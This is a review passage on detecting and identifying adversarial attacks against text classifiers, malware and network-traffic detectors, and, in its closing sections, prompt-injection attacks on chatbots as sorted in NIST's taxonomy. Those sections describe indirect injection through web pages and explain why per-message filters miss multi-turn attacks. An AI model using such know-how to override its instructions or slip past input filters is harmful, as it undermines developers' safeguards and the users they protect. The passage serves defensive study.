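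The grouping may also contain a mistake. Xie and colleagues write that they counted an attack as white-box if it needs the model's probabilities, but they list as black-box five attacks that Asthana and colleagues classify as grey-box. The PRAT study of image attacks has the same kind of inconsistency between its text and its table.

The classifiers did poorly on new kinds of text. Their average accuracy fell to between 50% and 55% when they were trained on attacks from one dataset and tested on another. Classifiers that used a general language model instead of the attacked model did worse on familiar datasets but better on new ones, where their accuracy was 54% to 63%.

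The researchers also tried to find the altered words. The general language model scored 0.74 and the attacked model 0.63, compared with 0.53 for random marking. On new datasets, the general model's score fell to 0.69 and the attacked model's to 0.28.

### Naming the attack in 1.5 million texts

TCAB, the Text Classification Attack Benchmark, is a much larger test of attack identification. It contains about 1.5 million successful attacks on three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) that the researchers trained on six datasets. The attacks come from two public libraries, TextAttack and OpenAttack. The researchers split the data by original text.

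There are 12 attacks, counting the two implementations of TextBugger separately. The researchers merged those two for the identification test, which left 12 possible answers (11 attacks and "clean"), so random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

In *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022) used three kinds of evidence: surface features such as capital letters and punctuation, the probability a language model assigned to each word, and the attacked model's response. Word probabilities serve a similar purpose to the method used in image systems, which estimate the clean image and subtract it, because an improbable word may have replaced the one the author wrote. Adding the word probabilities and model responses improved attack identification by 20% to 23% over a standard representation of the text.

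Their detectors were right 84% to 97% of the time, and their identification systems 45% to 71%, depending on the dataset and the attacked model. Asthana and colleagues later improved on this by adapting BERT to the task, reaching averages of 91.7% for detection and 66.7% for identification. Their best results for attacks on RoBERTa were:

| Dataset | Average words | Detection | Identification | Label preserved |
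|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change tweets | 17 | 91.8% | 80.4% | 48.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 97.3% | 78.9% | 52.4% |
| SST-2 film review phrases | 19 | 92.8% | 65.8% | 50.7% |
| Wikipedia comments | 68 | 92.8% | 56.7% | 81.2% |
| Hatebase tweets | 14 | 93.3% | 64.0% | 80.7% |
| Civil Comments, from news sites | 51 | 90.5% | 64.2% | 81.3% |

The last column gives the share of altered texts, across all three attacked models, that people still put in the original class. Changes to the class people assign are a much bigger problem here than they usually are with small changes to images. In the three sentiment datasets at the top, about half of the "successful" attacks also changed the label for human readers. A model that reads such a text correctly counts as fooled, which makes robust accuracy hard to interpret. The shares in this column may be somewhat too low, because the participants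 rated only altered texts and might have disputed some of the original labels as well.

As with images, identification is harder than detection. Xie and colleagues expected short texts to be especially hard, because they contain few changes. The table shows no clear sign of this, since the climate tweets are among the shortest texts but have the highest identification score.

Across all attacks, Asthana and colleagues also found only a weak relation between the number of changed words and success, weaker than one might expect from attacks on images. DeepWordBug, for example, changed about 20% of the words on average but produced more successful attacks than any other method.

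### Which attacks look alike

In the 2022 study, most attacks that replaced words were easier to tell apart than those that changed characters, because the language model's probabilities helped more with words. The exception was VIPER, which replaces letters with similar-looking ones, such as accented versions, and was easy to both detect and identify.

The system often confused two attacks, Genetic and HotFlip. TCAB classifies them as differing in both their access to the target model and the level at which they change text, so neither property explains the confusion. But both come from the OpenAttack library, which may have left its own traces in the text.

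TCAB's published examples give some support to this idea. In one comment that originally had "YOU" in capitals, Genetic changed an insult and also put "YOU" in lower case, while the attacks from TextAttack kept the capitals. OpenAttack's version of TextBugger added a space before a comma. The identification systems receive counts of capital letters and changes of case, so they could use such traces to recognise the library.

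This would be like saving clean photographs as JPEG files and altered ones as PNG files. It could raise detection scores as well, because the clean texts never passed through either library. The studies don't test this. Both libraries include TextBugger, so a simple test would be to train a system on one library's version and see whether it recognises the other's.

### Text attacks outside the training data

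Xie and colleagues also trained detectors with one attack left out. On average, a detector built from decision trees was right 86% of the time when it had to separate the missing attack from clean text, and a linear one 82%. Averaging over the six datasets gives these results for each attack:

| Attack left out | Linear detector | Decision trees | Range across datasets, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
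| FasterGenetic | 83.6% | 88.5% | 81.5–98.0% |
| VIPER | 81.2% | 84.6% | 66.1–95.2% |
| Pruthi | 80.6% | 84.1% | 69.3–98.3% |

FasterGenetic had several close relatives in the training data, including Genetic, so the first row is weak evidence about unseen families. VIPER is the closest to a family of its own. It was easy to detect when the training data included it, but otherwise the decision trees were right only 66% of the time on Civil Comments. Warped images were similarly the easiest to detect with training and the hardest without it, but one text attack isn't enough to establish a pattern.

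*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) describes a detector that alters the text further and measures how the classifier's scores change. The paper reports that the detector generalises strongly to other models, datasets and word-level attacks. This is evidence that detection transfers within one family, and it suggests that the poor results on new datasets in 2021 came partly from the particular measurements used.

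TCAB contains attacks that people can easily run from public libraries. Its results show how well a system might identify attackers who use these tools, but not how well it would identify attackers who also try to evade the detector. In work on images, attackers who tried to evade the detector lowered detection scores considerably.

### Programs that still have to run

A malware detector typically turns a program into a list of numbers that record features such as which permissions it requests and which functions it calls. An attacker could use PGD or a similar method to find a list that evades the detector, but there may be no program that produces exactly that list.

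Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of number lists the feature space. Let z be a program, φ(z) its list of features, and T a series of changes to the program. If the attacker wants to change the features by δ, the result is generally

φ(T(z)) = φ(z) + δ + η,

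where η stands for side effects. Suppose a detector flags programs with a score above zero, and a program scores 3. The attacker finds a feature that would lower the score by 4. If the code that adds this feature also brings in others that raise the score by 2, the new score is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the detector still flags the program.

Pierazzi and colleagues describe a problem-space attack by four constraints:

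| Constraint | For a program | For an image |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker may be able to add code but not remove it | Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255 |
| Preserved meaning | The program must still do what it did before | People must still see the same object |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Removing unused code must not undo the attack | Filtering must not undo the attack |
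| Plausibility | An analyst must not find the program odd | The picture must look like an ordinary picture |

The third constraint requires the attacker to avoid artefacts, which are leftovers that a simple filter could notice or remove. One earlier attack added permissions that the program didn't use, so a check for unused permissions would catch them. Another attack left traces that simple tools could find.

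No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore treat a program's meaning as preserved if the original and altered versions give the same result on every test in a set. Checking plausibility is harder to automate and often needs human judges.

These constraints can replace the norm in defining families. For example, attacks that may only add code form one family, and attacks that may also rewrite it form another. Pierazzi and colleagues found that limiting the size of the feature change is less relevant for real programs. Harmless extra code can change the features a lot, and even a tiny feature change may break the program.

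The researchers tested their own attack on a set of about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. It evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a version hardened against attack, and usually took a few minutes per app. This shows that the four constraints don't make attacks impractical. The researchers didn't test whether a second system could spot the alteration, so the results don't show how detection varies by family.

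The four constraints also apply to physical attacks, where the camera's noise and the image compression act as preprocessing.

### Network traffic

Altered network traffic has to follow the network's protocols, or other computers will reject it. According to *PLAA* (2026), following the protocols matters more than how closely the altered traffic resembles the malicious original. A norm budget limits how much the traffic can change but doesn't ensure that it still follows the protocols.

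*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the type of attack affects detection here too. Its attack uses a generative model to make altered traffic resemble real traffic, and keeps the traffic valid by changing features that are relatively independent of one another. On three datasets, detectors' AUROC was 0.267 to 0.534 lower on this attack than on older ones.

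AUROC can't exceed 1, so the detector that lost 0.534 scored at most 0.466 on the new attack, slightly worse than chance. That loss is much larger than the two to seven points an image detector lost on attacks outside its training data. Without detectors trained on the new attack for comparison, it isn't clear whether such traffic is hard to detect in general or only unfamiliar to this detector.

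Bakht, Shah and Bastian (2025), in *Towards Attribution in Network Attacks*, built a system to flag known intrusions, detect adversarial traffic, and identify the software tools that produced it. They report high detection accuracy on standard datasets. Traces of a particular software library, a source of error in the image and text studies, are useful evidence for identifying the tools. But a system that recognises a tool may fail when someone runs the same attack with different software.

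### How official taxonomies sort prompt attacks

An attacker may want a chatbot to produce something its developer has forbidden, reveal private information or misuse a connected tool. These attacks don't have to cause a wrong label or alter an existing input. The best-known threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions to the model. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it came first in the latest list of risks from OWASP, a software security organisation.

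The taxonomy that NIST (2025) published first separates direct from indirect attacks. In a direct attack, the attacker is the user. In an indirect one, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads for somebody else. NIST then sorts direct attacks mainly by how the attacker finds the text:

| Family | What defines it |
|---|---|
| Optimised strings | A search procedure computes the text |
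| Manual prompts | A person writes the text |
| Model-driven prompts | Another language model writes and improves the text |
| Multi-turn pressure | The attack builds up over several messages |

NIST discusses multi-turn attacks together with model-driven ones because people first ran multi-turn attacks by hand and later automated them. NIST's November 2026 draft also covers large language models and chatbots.

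These families overlap, as the image families do, because their names describe different properties of an attack. "Direct" and "indirect" describe who supplies the text, "optimised" describes how the attacker found it, and "multi-turn" describes how many messages the attack takes. An optimised string hidden in a web page is therefore both an optimised attack and an indirect one.

Optimised strings are most closely related to the older attacks. NIST traces some of them to methods for fooling text classifiers, including HotFlip, one of the attacks in TCAB. Some also work across many requests and on models the attacker can't inspect, as universal perturbations do for images.

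### Filters for prompts

Developers can put an input classifier in front of a language model to block suspicious prompts. The evidence available to this filter depends on the attack family. A language model may assign a low probability to a computed string, but NIST notes that attackers can also require the text to look natural. With indirect attacks, a sentence that would be legitimate in a user's message may be suspicious in a web page, so the filter also needs information about where the text came from.

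Multi-turn attacks are difficult for a filter that reads one message at a time, because each message may look harmless. Suppose such a filter flags 1% of ordinary messages and 2% of the messages in these attacks, and that the results are independent. Over ten messages, it flags at least one in

ordinary conversations: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%
attacks: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Scoring each message therefore gives a very different impression from scoring each conversation, so a fair comparison has to specify which it uses and also report false alarms.

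There is too little evidence to tell whether a filter trained on manual prompts also catches optimised strings or hidden instructions. NIST reports that leading models remain vulnerable to many of these attacks, but this finding doesn't show how often filters detect each family. TCAB doesn't settle the question either, because its attacks make small edits to existing texts, while someone attacking a chatbot can write a new prompt from scratch.
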